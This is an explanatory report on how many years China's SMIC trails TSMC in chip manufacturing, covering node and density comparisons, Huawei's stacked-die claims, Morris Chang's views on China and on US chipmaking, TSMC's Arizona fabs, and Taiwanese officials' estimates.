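# What Taiwan's and TSMC's leaders say about how far China trails in chipmaking

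## What does it mean to say that China is years behind in chipmaking?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Morris Chang founded it in 1987, and it makes the most advanced processors for Apple, Nvidia and AMD. The largest foundry in mainland China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), founded in 2000 and based in Shanghai. Its best-known customer is Huawei, the Shenzhen maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, develops the Kirin processors for Huawei's phones and the Ascend processors Huawei sells for AI.

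Since 2021, Chang, later TSMC chairmen and several Taiwanese ministers have said publicly how many years SMIC is behind TSMC. Their answers range from about five to more than ten, partly because they disagree and partly because "years behind" can refer to several different quantities.

SMIC makes Huawei's chips because American rules stopped TSMC from doing so. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2019. In 2020 it barred foundries worldwide from using American tools to make Huawei's chips without a license, and that December it added SMIC to the blacklist. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits in 2023. The Dutch position matters most because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV lithography machines, the newest kind, and has never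 shipped one to China. According to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, ASML is allowed to sell Chinese customers only its older DUV machines.

### Nodes, lithography and yield

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Node labels, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 2 nm, once gave the length of part of a transistor. Now they are just names, and two companies' 7 nm processes can differ considerably. A newer node packs more transistors into each square millimeter, and each transistor needs less energy to switch. Engineers therefore often compare nodes by density, in millions of transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²), though there is more than one way to calculate it.

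The hard part is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines of the kind SMIC uses for its finest work use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 nanometers for EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines. With a single DUV exposure, a foundry can print parallel lines at a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of about 80 nanometers. To print finer lines, it prints a row of ridges, coats their side walls with a thin film and removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, which halves the pitch. Repeating the process on those walls reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original.

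*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reconstructs how SMIC does this in its newest process. (STEEL is the teardown lab of the research firm SemiAnalysis. It takes products apart to find out who made their chips and how.) SMIC starts with ridges 128 nanometers apart and ends with silicon fins 32 nanometers apart. These fins are the upright slivers that form the transistors. SMIC also needs quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wiring, where TSMC's comparable process needs only double patterning. Quadruple patterning requires more masks (the stencils for each exposure) and more processing steps, and it creates more chances for one pattern to land slightly out of line with the last.

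Those misalignments lower the yield, the share of a wafer's chips that work. A foundry can therefore make chips at a given density and still struggle to sell them.

### Three ways to count the years

Backward lag is how long ago TSMC first mass-produced what SMIC mass-produces now. TSMC began mass-producing 7 nm chips in 2018. SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, N+2, appeared in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip and is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's. The backward lag in 2023 was therefore five years.

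The result of this subtraction depends on which process is counted and when. SMIC had already shipped an earlier 7 nm process, N+1, in 2022, and counting from that one gives a lag of four years. Backward lag also grows by a year every year until the follower ships something better. N+2 was still SMIC's best process in the autumn of 2025, so by then the same subtraction gave seven years.

SMIC's next improved process appeared at the end of 2025, in the Kirin 9030. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the chip reverse-engineering firm TechInsights, identified it as N+3, a refinement of SMIC's 7 nm technology that remains "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. STEEL Team and colleagues later measured N+3's density at 113.4 MTr/mm², compared with 107.7 for TSMC's N6, which entered volume production in 2020. The backward lag was therefore five years when N+3 appeared,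 and is about six in late 2026.

Rounding N+3 up to 5 nm would not change the answer, because TSMC's 5 nm process also dates from 2020. TSMC used it that year to make Huawei's Kirin 9000, according to Tom's Hardware. But someone who counts N+3 as a 7 nm process can fairly say that China was seven years behind at launch and is eight years behind now.

| TSMC process | TSMC in mass production | SMIC process of the same class | SMIC in a shipping product | Backward lag at that date |
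|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (N7) | 2018 | N+2 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 6 nm (N6) | 2020 | N+3 | late 2025 | 5 years |
| 5 nm (N5) | 2020 | none | | |
| 3 nm (N3) | late 2022 | none | | |
| 2 nm (N2) | late 2025 | none | | |

Two full generations, 5 nm and 3 nm, lie between N+3 and the 2 nm process that TSMC has used in mass production since late 2025. Individual measurements can obscure this gap. The lowest wiring layer in N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nanometers, finer than the 36 nanometers in Intel's latest laptop processors, which are made with a far more advanced process. STEEL Team and colleagues put that comparison in their paper's title but call it cherry-picked.

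*Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC but did not explain how it reached that figure. The figure fits the backward lag of N+3 and is probably best read as a measure of that lag.

Another approach is to compare finished products, regardless of how the foundry made them. STEEL Team and colleagues found the Kirin 9030 Pro roughly level with three-year-old Android flagships. The gap in energy use was wider. Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950DT, an AI chip, delivers about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and infers a lag of four years. These comparisons reflect both SMIC's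 manufacturing and Huawei's design. Design can partly make up for a weak manufacturing process or waste a good one, so a three-year gap between phones doesn't imply that the foundries are three years apart.

Forward lag is how long SMIC will take to mass-produce what TSMC mass-produces now. If SMIC reached every node exactly five years after TSMC, the forward and backward lags would both be about five years. If SMIC moves from node to node more slowly than TSMC did, the forward lag will be longer than the backward lag.

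There are good reasons to expect SMIC to take longer than TSMC did. TSMC took about five years to get from N6 to 2 nm, and at the same pace from late 2025, SMIC would get there around 2030. But TSMC had EUV machines. STEEL Team and colleagues sketch what SMIC could do without them. A hypothetical N+4, with quadruple patterning on more layers, might reach 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's 5 nm. A hypothetical N+5, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, might reach 163.6 million. Epoch AI gives about 224 million for N3P, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process. SMIC would therefore still be short of 3 nm density, and further short of 2 nm, after two more generations, each harder than the last.

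Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly 5 nm-class density until at least the end of the decade. If so, SMIC's 2 nm process would come in the 2030s, though nobody can confidently say when. People who say China is "five years" behind and people who say "ten or more" may agree on every fact about today's factories, because the larger number also includes a forecast about Chinese engineering and export controls that nobody can check until the time has passed.

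### The Chinese EUV machine

Much of that forecast depends on when China can build its own EUV machines. It has a prototype, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had produced no chips as of August 2026. Even in the older DUV technology, China had only begun limited production of advanced machines, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July. James puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

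In October, a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype of one component of an EUV machine, a light source with an output of 15 watts and, it claimed, 90% Chinese content. Commercial EUV machines need several hundred watts, because a weak source means long exposures and few wafers per hour. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put this source three to five years from mass production, which means 2029 to 2031. A working machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer accurately at high speed, and a foundry must then learn to use the machine. Later that month, Jo (2026) concluded in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that China was still far behind ASML.

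ASML's history is a rough guide to how long it takes to get from a prototype EUV machine to volume production. It shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and TSMC's first EUV process entered volume production in 2019. A follower that knows EUV can work, and can hire people who have made it work, should need less than thirteen years. But a laboratory prototype is weak evidence that it will produce chips within two or three years.

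### What Huawei means by "1.4 nm"

Huawei says it can get around the problem. On May 25, 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, the head of its semiconductor business, He Tingbo, presented what the company calls the Tau Scaling Law. Tau (τ) is the engineering symbol for a time constant, which here means the time signals take to get through a transistor, a wire or a whole computer. She proposed judging progress by how much designers cut that time rather than by how much they shrink the transistor. The main technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two pieces of silicon (dies) stacked face to face with very dense connections, so that signals travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across.

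Bloomberg reported that Huawei would make 1.4 nm chips by 2031 and that TSMC had said it would mass-produce them in 2028. Those dates suggest that China is three years behind and catching up. But Huawei (2026) itself said only that its high-end chips in 2031 would have a transistor density "equivalent to" that of a 1.4 nm process. It did not say that SMIC or anyone else in China would have such a process.

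The equivalence depends on Huawei's method of calculating density, which divides the transistors in all the stacked layers by the area the stack covers. By that method, its 2031 target is 295 MTr/mm². STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same method to an AMD processor that stacks TSMC's 2 nm silicon on its 3 nm silicon, and got 460.2 MTr/mm² for 2026. TSMC's customers can also stack dies, and they start from denser ones. The three-year figure compares a stack with a single layer, so it should not be used to measure the foundry gap.

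Hutcheson (2026), TechInsights' long-time industry analyst, was scathing in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, finding "little new" in the speech and writing that HiSilicon had simply rebranded advanced packaging. Hutcheson said ideas for stacking logic have been around for five decades but saw little adoption because of cost and heat. The one real unknown Hutcheson saw is how good China's chip-design software has become. STEEL Team and colleagues see more novelty in the proposal, pointing out that AMD puts memory above or below its logic, whereas Huawei proposed to divide the logic itself.

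The first chip to use the technique, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in the autumn of 2026, and teardowns soon followed. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes two bonded dies, the upper made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Each major block spans both dies, but in the main processor core most of the computing circuits are on the upper die and the caches are on the lower. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, likewise reports that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. This design is a finer-grained version of AMD's cache stacking, and is closer to Hutcheson's description than to the announcement.

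According to Huawei's figures, which the market researcher TrendForce relayed, density rises from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the new chip. The 155 million is well above the 113.4 million that STEEL Team and colleagues give for N+3, which shows how much the counting method matters. The two dies are the same size, so if the 238 million covers both layers, each layer averages 119 million. In that case, the silicon is less dense than in the Kirin 9030 Pro, and Huawei is using more of it.

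The Kirin 9050 Pro may still be a good chip. Huawei claims that, at equal performance, its AI unit uses 66% less power than its predecessor's and its graphics unit 58% less. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that the chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple's phone chips from about four years to about three. If so, Huawei's finished chips gained about a year on Apple's, while SMIC's manufacturing process remained as far behind as before.

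### Yield, cost and volume

A node comparison treats a process as something a foundry either has or lacks. It says nothing about how many good chips come out or what they cost, and for AI processors, which are very large, this matters a great deal. If defects fall at random over a wafer, with D of them per square centimeter, the share of flawless dies of area A is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

SMIC does not publish its defect density. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.3 defects per cm². A phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030, about 1.4 cm², would then yield 66%. Each of the two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 6.65 cm² and would yield 14%, though designers recover some defective dies by switching off faulty cores. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) used similar reasoning to argue that N+3 was good enough for phones but not viable for data-center chips.

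Huawei switched to smaller dies in the Ascend 950, which uses two of about 4 cm² each. At the same assumed defect density, these would yield 30%. Epoch AI thinks they are made on N+3 and that Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. The process therefore seems usable for AI chips, but each smaller die does less, so Huawei needs more dies and more packaging for the same computing power.

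Stacking creates its own yield problem. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei favors bonding whole wafers, partly because export controls cover that equipment less tightly than the tools for placing single dies. But this method bonds bad dies along with good ones. If two wafers each yield 66%, only about 44% of the stacks will have two working layers, before counting any damage from bonding.

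Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia, whose main manufacturer is TSMC. Each Nvidia chip is also far more powerful. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts the company's large data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of Huawei's production for the year.

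SMIC accounts for only part of this shortfall. Epoch AI finds that the tightest limit on Huawei's Ascend production in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It also finds that Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled foreign parts, including processor dies made by TSMC. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, whichever node SMIC had reached by then.

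## What has Morris Chang said about China's lag and about making chips in the United States?

Morris Chang, born in Ningbo in 1931, spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments before he founded TSMC. He retired in 2018, so his statements since then are his own views, not the company's.

### His remarks on China, 2021 to 2023

At a forum in Taipei in April 2021, Chang said that mainland China was still five years behind TSMC in manufacturing after 20 years and tens of billions of dollars in chip subsidies. He said it was one to two years behind the US and Taiwan in designing logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and was "not yet a competitor", according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC founder Morris Chang says China's semiconductor industry still five years behind* (2021). The Taipei Times reported the manufacturing gap as "at least five years".

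Chang didn't explain how he got his number, but it is easy to reproduce. SMIC's best mass-produced chips were then 14 nm, and TSMC had started making comparable ones in 2015, which gives a backward lag of about six years. Asia Times quoted Sebastian Hou, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, who looked at the same 14 nm chips and put SMIC "nine years and three generations" behind (10, 7 and 5 nm). Nine years is too long for a backward lag, so Hou was probably estimating the forward lag.

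Chang gave his next estimate on March 16, 2023, at an event with Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*. Wu and Goh reported for Reuters that he put China five or six years behind Taiwan. A longer Reuters story, carried by TechCentral, gave the lag as "at least five or six years", and the Taipei Times reported six. By then SMIC had shipped its first 7 nm chips, and TSMC's dated from 2018, so the backward lag was again about five years. If Chang's two estimates are right, SMIC advanced at nearly TSMC's pace between them.

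At the same event, Chang said of Washington's effort to slow China down, "I might say I support it," according to a Straits Times article on Magzter. He agreed with the embargo and the blacklist but didn't elaborate.

Morris Chang said "We control all the choke points" in an August 2023 New York Times profile by Paul Mozur and John Liu (excerpted by the blogger dslee1, 2023). By "we" he meant the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. He thought that China "can't really do anything" if these countries chose to choke it.

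That claim was too strong. Within weeks, Huawei was selling a phone with a chip made on SMIC's N+2 process, and N+3 has since followed. China remains cut off from EUV machines, but it could still do a good deal with the older DUV machines it had already bought.

By October 2023, Chang sounded more worried. "I think that decoupling will ultimately slow down everybody," he said at the Asia Society in New York, the Taipei Times reported. He said the immediate purpose of decoupling was to slow China, and he thought it was working. He also said that many past economic conflicts between established and rising powers had ended in war.

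Chang's three remarks of 2023 are mostly consistent. One can believe that the allies have the power to slow China, that they are right to use it, and that everyone will suffer for it. The hardest part to reconcile with the rest is "China can't really do anything", because a country that could do nothing would hardly need slowing. Chang had already acknowledged the harm in March, when he declared globalisation in chips dead and predicted that higher costs would slow the spread of chips. But he never said, at least in these remarks, how much harm would be too much.

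Chang's last known estimate of China's lag, "five or six years," dates from March 2023. In late 2026, it is more than three and a half years old and predates SMIC's two latest processes and TSMC's 2 nm process. The second volume of his autobiography came out in November 2024, but it covers 1964 to 2018 and, as Design & Reuse (2024) noted, stops before the trade war.

### Why he doubts American chipmaking

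Chang set out his case most fully in *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022), a podcast interview from the Brookings Institution, which TSMC helps to fund. He begins by saying that the US had plenty of manufacturing talent in the 1950s and 1960s, but that from the 1970s on this talent moved to better-paid work in chip design, finance and the internet industry. Chang thinks this shift was good for the country and a problem only for someone who wants to make chips there.

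Taiwan still has such people. MIT News' *Morris Chang ’52, SM ’53 describes the secrets of semiconductor success* summarizes an October 2023 talk at MIT in which Chang credited trade schools whose students hope to make a good living as technicians. He also stressed that few employees leave. Turnover matters in a chip factory (a fab) because much of the skill is knowing how particular machines go wrong, and technicians who quit take that knowledge with them. Chang also did not expect TSMC to solve the problem by sending managers from Taiwan. In 2021, according to Asia Times, he warned that executives who get top results at home might not get them abroad.

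His second reason is the experience curve, the observation that unit costs fall as a manufacturer's total past output grows. In its usual form, the cost of the *n*th unit is

$$C(n) = C_1\, n^{-b}$$

so each doubling of total output cuts the cost by the same percentage. Chang's addition is that the curve works "only when you have a common location". "Learning is local," he told the MIT audience.

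A new plant's costs could depend heavily on how much of their knowledge engineers share. In a made-up but plausible example, each doubling of accumulated output cuts costs by 20%. If engineers shared everything they learned, a new plant abroad would start at the Taiwanese cost. If they shared nothing, a plant with a quarter of Taiwan's accumulated output would be two doublings behind and have costs 56% higher than Taiwan's. A plant with an eighth of the output would have costs nearly twice as high as Taiwan's.

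"Local" seems to mean close enough for engineers to come in person, and with the same work habits. It can cover several cities, since TSMC's main Taiwanese sites are in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan. Chang has praised the high-speed trains that let staff rotate among them without moving house.

Those habits are his third reason. He said in March 2023 that if a machine breaks at one in the morning in Taiwan, it is working again by two, whereas in the US it would not be fixed until the next day. Fabs run very expensive equipment around the clock, so a machine that is idle overnight still costs money and delays the wafers waiting for it.

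Chang bases his estimates of American chipmaking costs partly on experience. TSMC has run a plant in Camas, Washington, since the late 1990s. (Chang places it in Oregon, but it is across the river from Portland.) TSMC expected costs there to match Taiwan's, which he now calls "extremely naive". It changed managers and engineers and sent people from Taiwan. Performance improved, but after 25 years the same product still cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. The plant made money, so TSMC kept it but didn't expand it. In March 2023, the Taipei Times reported, he said that 50% had been an underestimate and that American costs might be twice Taiwan's. He doesn't seem to have shown a calculation for the higher number.

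Chang therefore concluded in 2022 that the American effort would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". He predicted that the US would increase its chipmaking "somewhat", but at a high unit cost, and that the chips would be uncompetitive on the world market. He didn't expect tens of billions of dollars in subsidies to change that.

He also assumed that there would be no war over Taiwan, and said that if there were one, Americans would have more than chips to worry about. This is the weakest step in his argument. A blockade or a major earthquake could cut off Taiwan's chips without starting a world war, and factories in Arizona would then be worth a lot, even at twice the cost. They are useful as insurance even if the supply is never cut off.

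### How the two views fit together

Chang's views on China and on America both rest on the premise that money alone doesn't buy manufacturing skill. China spent heavily for 20 years and stayed five years behind. His 2021 figures fit this premise, since they put China much closer in design than in manufacturing after the same two decades. He expected American subsidies to disappoint for the same reason. TSMC's current chairman, C.C. Wei, gives the premise some support. Although TSMC has more money and experience than anyone else, he said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts."

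But the premise has different consequences for the two countries. Chang says the US lacks people who want factory work, and more time won't necessarily produce them. At MIT, he tied success in chipmaking to a country's stage of economic development. He said the US had Taiwan's advantages in the 1950s and 1960s, and that India, Vietnam or Indonesia might have them decades from now. China isn't on that list in MIT News's report, but it has many engineers and technicians and a large manufacturing sector to employ them. On labor alone, Chang's theory should make China a dangerous competitor. Other things must therefore hold it back in his account, mainly the time that learning takes and the equipment it can't buy.

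The US has an advantage over China because TSMC is willing to build there and can bring its own processes and experienced staff, while China's SMIC has to learn mostly by itself. TSMC's work in Arizona is therefore a good test of whether its know-how is tied to Taiwan.

### What has happened in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, after Chang had retired. He says the company did so at the urging of the US government. In April 2021, Mark Liu, then chairman, hoped that Arizona could take over some 5 nm production in about two years. In July 2023, TSMC postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment, the kind of problem Chang had predicted. Production began in late 2024 on 4 nm, a refinement of the 5 nm process.

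The second fab will make 3 nm chips. In March 2023 Reuters expected it to start in 2026. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that the building is finished, that TSMC is installing the equipment and that it has moved volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027. That is earlier than TSMC's previous plan but about a year later than the 2023 plan.

TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022. Arizona will therefore have a backward lag of nearly five years at that node, about the same as SMIC's when its latest process appeared. The two are not equally capable, though, because Arizona can get EUV machines and the finished manufacturing process whenever TSMC decides to provide them.

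Chang's theory has done worst at predicting yield. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who then ran TSMC's American subsidiary, said that yields in Arizona's early production were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. A few months later, Wei described the yield as comparable to Taiwan's. Both statements come from the company, and 4 nm was by then a mature process with most of its problems solved. Still, if learning were strictly local, a new plant should have had poor yields for a long time, and it apparently didn't.

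The evidence on cost supports Chang more. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that the American subsidiary's profit fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (little more than $1 million) in the third, and suggests that a recovery might have to wait for the second fab. Quarterly profits fluctuate when a company is building, so a single quarter proves little. TSMC's own forecast for its margins is a better guide.

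Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, and TSMC's was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. On the July call, TSMC forecast that its new overseas plants would lower that margin by two to three percentage points in their early years and three to four later. If those plants brought in a tenth of revenue and lowered the margin by 2.5 points, their own margin would be about 45%, against 70% in Taiwan. At equal prices, their chips would then cost about 1.8 times as much to make. If they brought in 15% of revenue, the ratio would be about 1.6. Both ratios fall within Chang's range of 1.5 to 2. This estimate is rough, because the overseas plants include those in Japan and Germany and because new fabs are always expensive at first. It also assumes equal prices, but 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reports Wei saying that prices depend on where TSMC makes the wafer. If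 American wafers sell for more, the true cost ratio is higher.

The Arizona project has grown far beyond what Chang seems to have expected. TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion. The plan had reached $40 billion by the end of 2022, and in March 2025 TSMC raised it from $65 billion to $165 billion, with six fabs planned, as Fortune reported. In July 2026 Wei added another $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) counted four more wafer fabs plus packaging plants. On the call, Wei spoke of "four or more" and agreed with an analyst that this included packaging, so the number of new wafer fabs is a little uncertain. In October Wei said that TSMC was also looking at Texas.

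This record supports a strong argument that Arizona has proved Chang wrong. The plant works, and its yields match Taiwan's. Its chips cost more, but customers such as Apple and Nvidia still want them, and TSMC's 67.7% margin already includes the overseas plants. The company expects the start-up of its 2 nm process to hurt margins more in the second half of 2026 than all its overseas plants do. Washington's direct grant to TSMC, up to $6.6 billion, is a small part of the $265 billion investment, so the subsidies Chang thought inadequate have come with far more private money. TSMC has also increased its investment more than twentyfold, which it wouldn't do if it considered the effort futile.

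That case rebuts his forecast of uncompetitive chips, at least for now, but his forecast of high costs looks about right. Chips made in the United States can cost more and still compete because AI has made advanced chips so scarce that buyers will pay extra for them, wherever they come from. Politics matters too, since TSMC has good reason to please a US government that can impose tariffs. Chang's forecast will get a harder test when demand falls and TSMC has to choose which fabs to keep full.

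TSMC's yields in Arizona suggest that it can transfer what it has learned to an overseas plant when the company and the machines are the same. They are little evidence of how fast China will catch up, because SMIC has hired engineers from Taiwan but can't import the same machines or the rest of TSMC's knowledge.

### Taiwan's ministers on American capacity

On July 1, 2026, President Trump said on Fox Business that the US could have 50% of the chip market by the time he left office. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, answered the next day that TSMC had announced 16 plants in Taiwan. *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US*, by the Indian news agency ANI (2026), reported him as saying that the US would not reach that number "no matter how many fabs" it built.

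Two weeks later, TSMC raised its planned American total to 12 chip and packaging facilities, according to Verdict. That is still fewer than Kung's 16, but "no matter how many" was a bold claim. TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) makes clear that the 16 are only the plants under construction or planned. They exclude the fabs TSMC already runs in Taiwan, so Kung's conclusion is safer than his count suggests. In January, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Wei said that a significant share of future 2 nm capacity would be in the US, with Taiwan remaining the main base.

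Trump's 50% goal looks out of reach on that schedule. TrendForce forecast in late 2024 that the American share of advanced chip production would rise from 9% to 21% by 2027, the Taipei Times reported. Even that would be more than the modest increase Chang expected.

Taiwan's government cares about which chips TSMC makes abroad as well as how many. *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (Chuang, 2026) reports that after the July announcement the government said it respected companies' expansion in the US. It also promised to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). That should be easy for the next few years, because TSMC plans to mass-produce its next process, A14, in 2028, only about a year after Arizona starts 3 nm production. The promise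 will become harder to keep if an American president or American customers ask for A14 in Arizona as soon as Taiwan has it.

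## What do TSMC's later chairmen and Taiwanese officials say about SMIC and Huawei?

Morris Chang estimated how many years China was behind. His successors as TSMC chairman, Mark Liu until June 2024 and C.C. Wei since then, have sounded more confident, but when shareholders asked about competitors, they said TSMC would stay ahead without saying by how many years. Taiwanese government officials have given larger estimates than Chang's, most notably a science minister who said in 2024 that China was at least ten years behind.

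### The chairmen: "impossible" and "not afraid"

At Liu's last shareholders' meeting, on June 4, 2024, an investor asked how TSMC saw Huawei as a competitor in the foundry business. Focus Taiwan's *China will struggle to challenge for semiconductor supremacy* (2024) reports that he called it "impossible" for Huawei to catch up. In a fuller account by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, Liu said that TSMC would always have competitors and that it concentrated on whether its own progress was fast enough. He added that he had meant to let Wei, then the company's president, answer, but decided that Wei needn't bother because Huawei simply couldn't catch up.

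It is a little unclear what couldn't happen. In TMTPost's account Liu was discussing whether Huawei would overtake TSMC, and the words "catch up" are the reporter's, in brackets. TrendForce's *End of an Era under Mark Liu’s Leadership* (2024), which draws on Taiwan's Commercial Times, has him saying only that TSMC was unlikely to be overtaken. Huawei and SMIC could come within a year of TSMC without ever overtaking it, so the weaker claim is compatible with almost any lag. (Wccftech's *TSMC Believes Its Impossible For Huawei “China” To Catch Up* (2024) credits the word "impossible" to Wei, probably because of Liu's aside about letting him answer.)

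Liu gave only one reason, that TSMC is ahead and will stay ahead if it keeps moving at least as fast as its rivals. That's true, but he said nothing about SMIC's machines, yields or plans.

Two years later, Howard Liu (2026) reported in *‘Not afraid’: TSMC brushes off mainland chip rivals amid AI boom* that Wei had told the June 4 shareholders' meeting that TSMC was "not afraid" of competition from mainland China. Other accounts of the meeting suggest that his remark was broader. According to Taiwan's Central News Agency, Wei was answering a shareholder who had asked about Intel and Samsung. KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*, a republished Nikkei Asia story, reports that Wei said TSMC had met every sort of rival over 30 or 40 years and was "not afraid of competition". He added that it had won in the past and would go on winning. The remark applies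 to all of TSMC's rivals, including those in China, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks of SMIC.

His other boasts are just as general. "No one can compete with us so far," he said in June 2024 of TSMC's position in the AI boom, according to Wang in *TSMC optimistic as it rides AI wave*. techsoda reported in *TSMC Chairman Gives Optimistic Outlook Amid Global Uncertainty* that he said at the 2025 meeting that TSMC feared nothing except a global downturn. The closest he has come to giving a number relevant to SMIC was in July 2026, when he said that a new process takes five to seven years to bring to volume, but he wasn't talking about China.

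Wei got one question about Chinese competition in 2026, and it concerned older chips. A shareholder asked how TSMC's Nanjing fab, built for 16 nm production, would hold up as rivals added capacity in mature processes, and how much TSMC could lose there in a "force majeure" event, which the Liberty Times took to mean a war. Wei answered that the fab kept improving, was now very competitive and had strong support from the local government. He said a war would not happen.

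He had reasons to be polite. The Nanjing fab depends on the goodwill of Chinese officials and on American permission to import tools, which Washington has granted one year at a time since the start of 2026. But Taiwanese chipmakers have the most to fear from China in mature chips. Howard Liu notes that SMIC's factories were fuller in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even though the company had added capacity.

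At the news conference after the meeting, Wei called a competitor's plan to catch TSMC within ten years "totally a pipe dream", and said the same competitor had set itself that goal 20 years earlier. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, makes clear that he meant TSMC's South Korean rival, in other words Samsung, and not a Chinese company. The Hong Kong China News Agency's report of his claim that Taiwan would keep its advantage "forever" also makes this clear from the context.

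The Samsung comparison is still useful because it shows that TSMC's shareholders may learn little from a lag measured in years. Samsung can buy EUV machines and announced 3 nm production in mid-2022, about six months before TSMC. Yet Herald Corp, citing TrendForce, puts Samsung's share of the foundry market in 2025 at 7.2%, against 69.9% for TSMC. If a rival with the best equipment and no lag by start date can have so small a share, SMIC could catch up by several nodes and still take few of TSMC's customers outside China. The argument is much weaker inside China, where Huawei can't use TSMC.

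### Three years or ten

A dispute over how far SMIC trails TSMC began in August 2024, when Nikkei Asia reported on a teardown of Huawei's Pura 70 Pro phone by TechanaLye, a Tokyo research company. TechanaLye compared the phone's processor, the Kirin 9010, which SMIC made on a 7 nm process, with the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process. SMIC's chip measured 118.4 mm² and TSMC's 107.8 mm², and they performed about the same. Nikkei dated the older chip to a 2021 phone and the newer one to 2024, so TechanaLye's chief executive, Hiroharu Shimizu, concluded that SMIC was three years behind TSMC. He acknowledged that the two companies' yields differed.

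On September 30, Wu Pei-yi, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, asked Wu Cheng-wen, the science minister and head of the National Science and Technology Council, whether that was accurate. The minister said he had doubts about the report. He thought TSMC "should be at least 10 years ahead", particularly now that it could make 2 nm chips, according to Shan (2024), in *China is 10 years behind Taiwan on chips*. Taiwan News reported his answer as "over 10 years".

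TechanaLye estimated the lag by comparing products, one of the methods that give a short lag. It also understated the time between the products it compared. Huawei first sold the Kirin 9000 in the Mate 40 in October 2020, and released the Pura 70 Pro three and a half years later, in April 2024.

A more serious objection is that any comparison of finished products credits SMIC with Huawei's design work. TSMC's first 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimeter, and its 5 nm process fits about 138 million. If SMIC's process matched TSMC's 7 nm, the Kirin 9010 had room for about 10.8 billion transistors, against 14.9 billion for the older chip. These figures assume peak densities, so the real counts will differ. Huawei's engineers apparently got similar performance from about a quarter fewer transistors.

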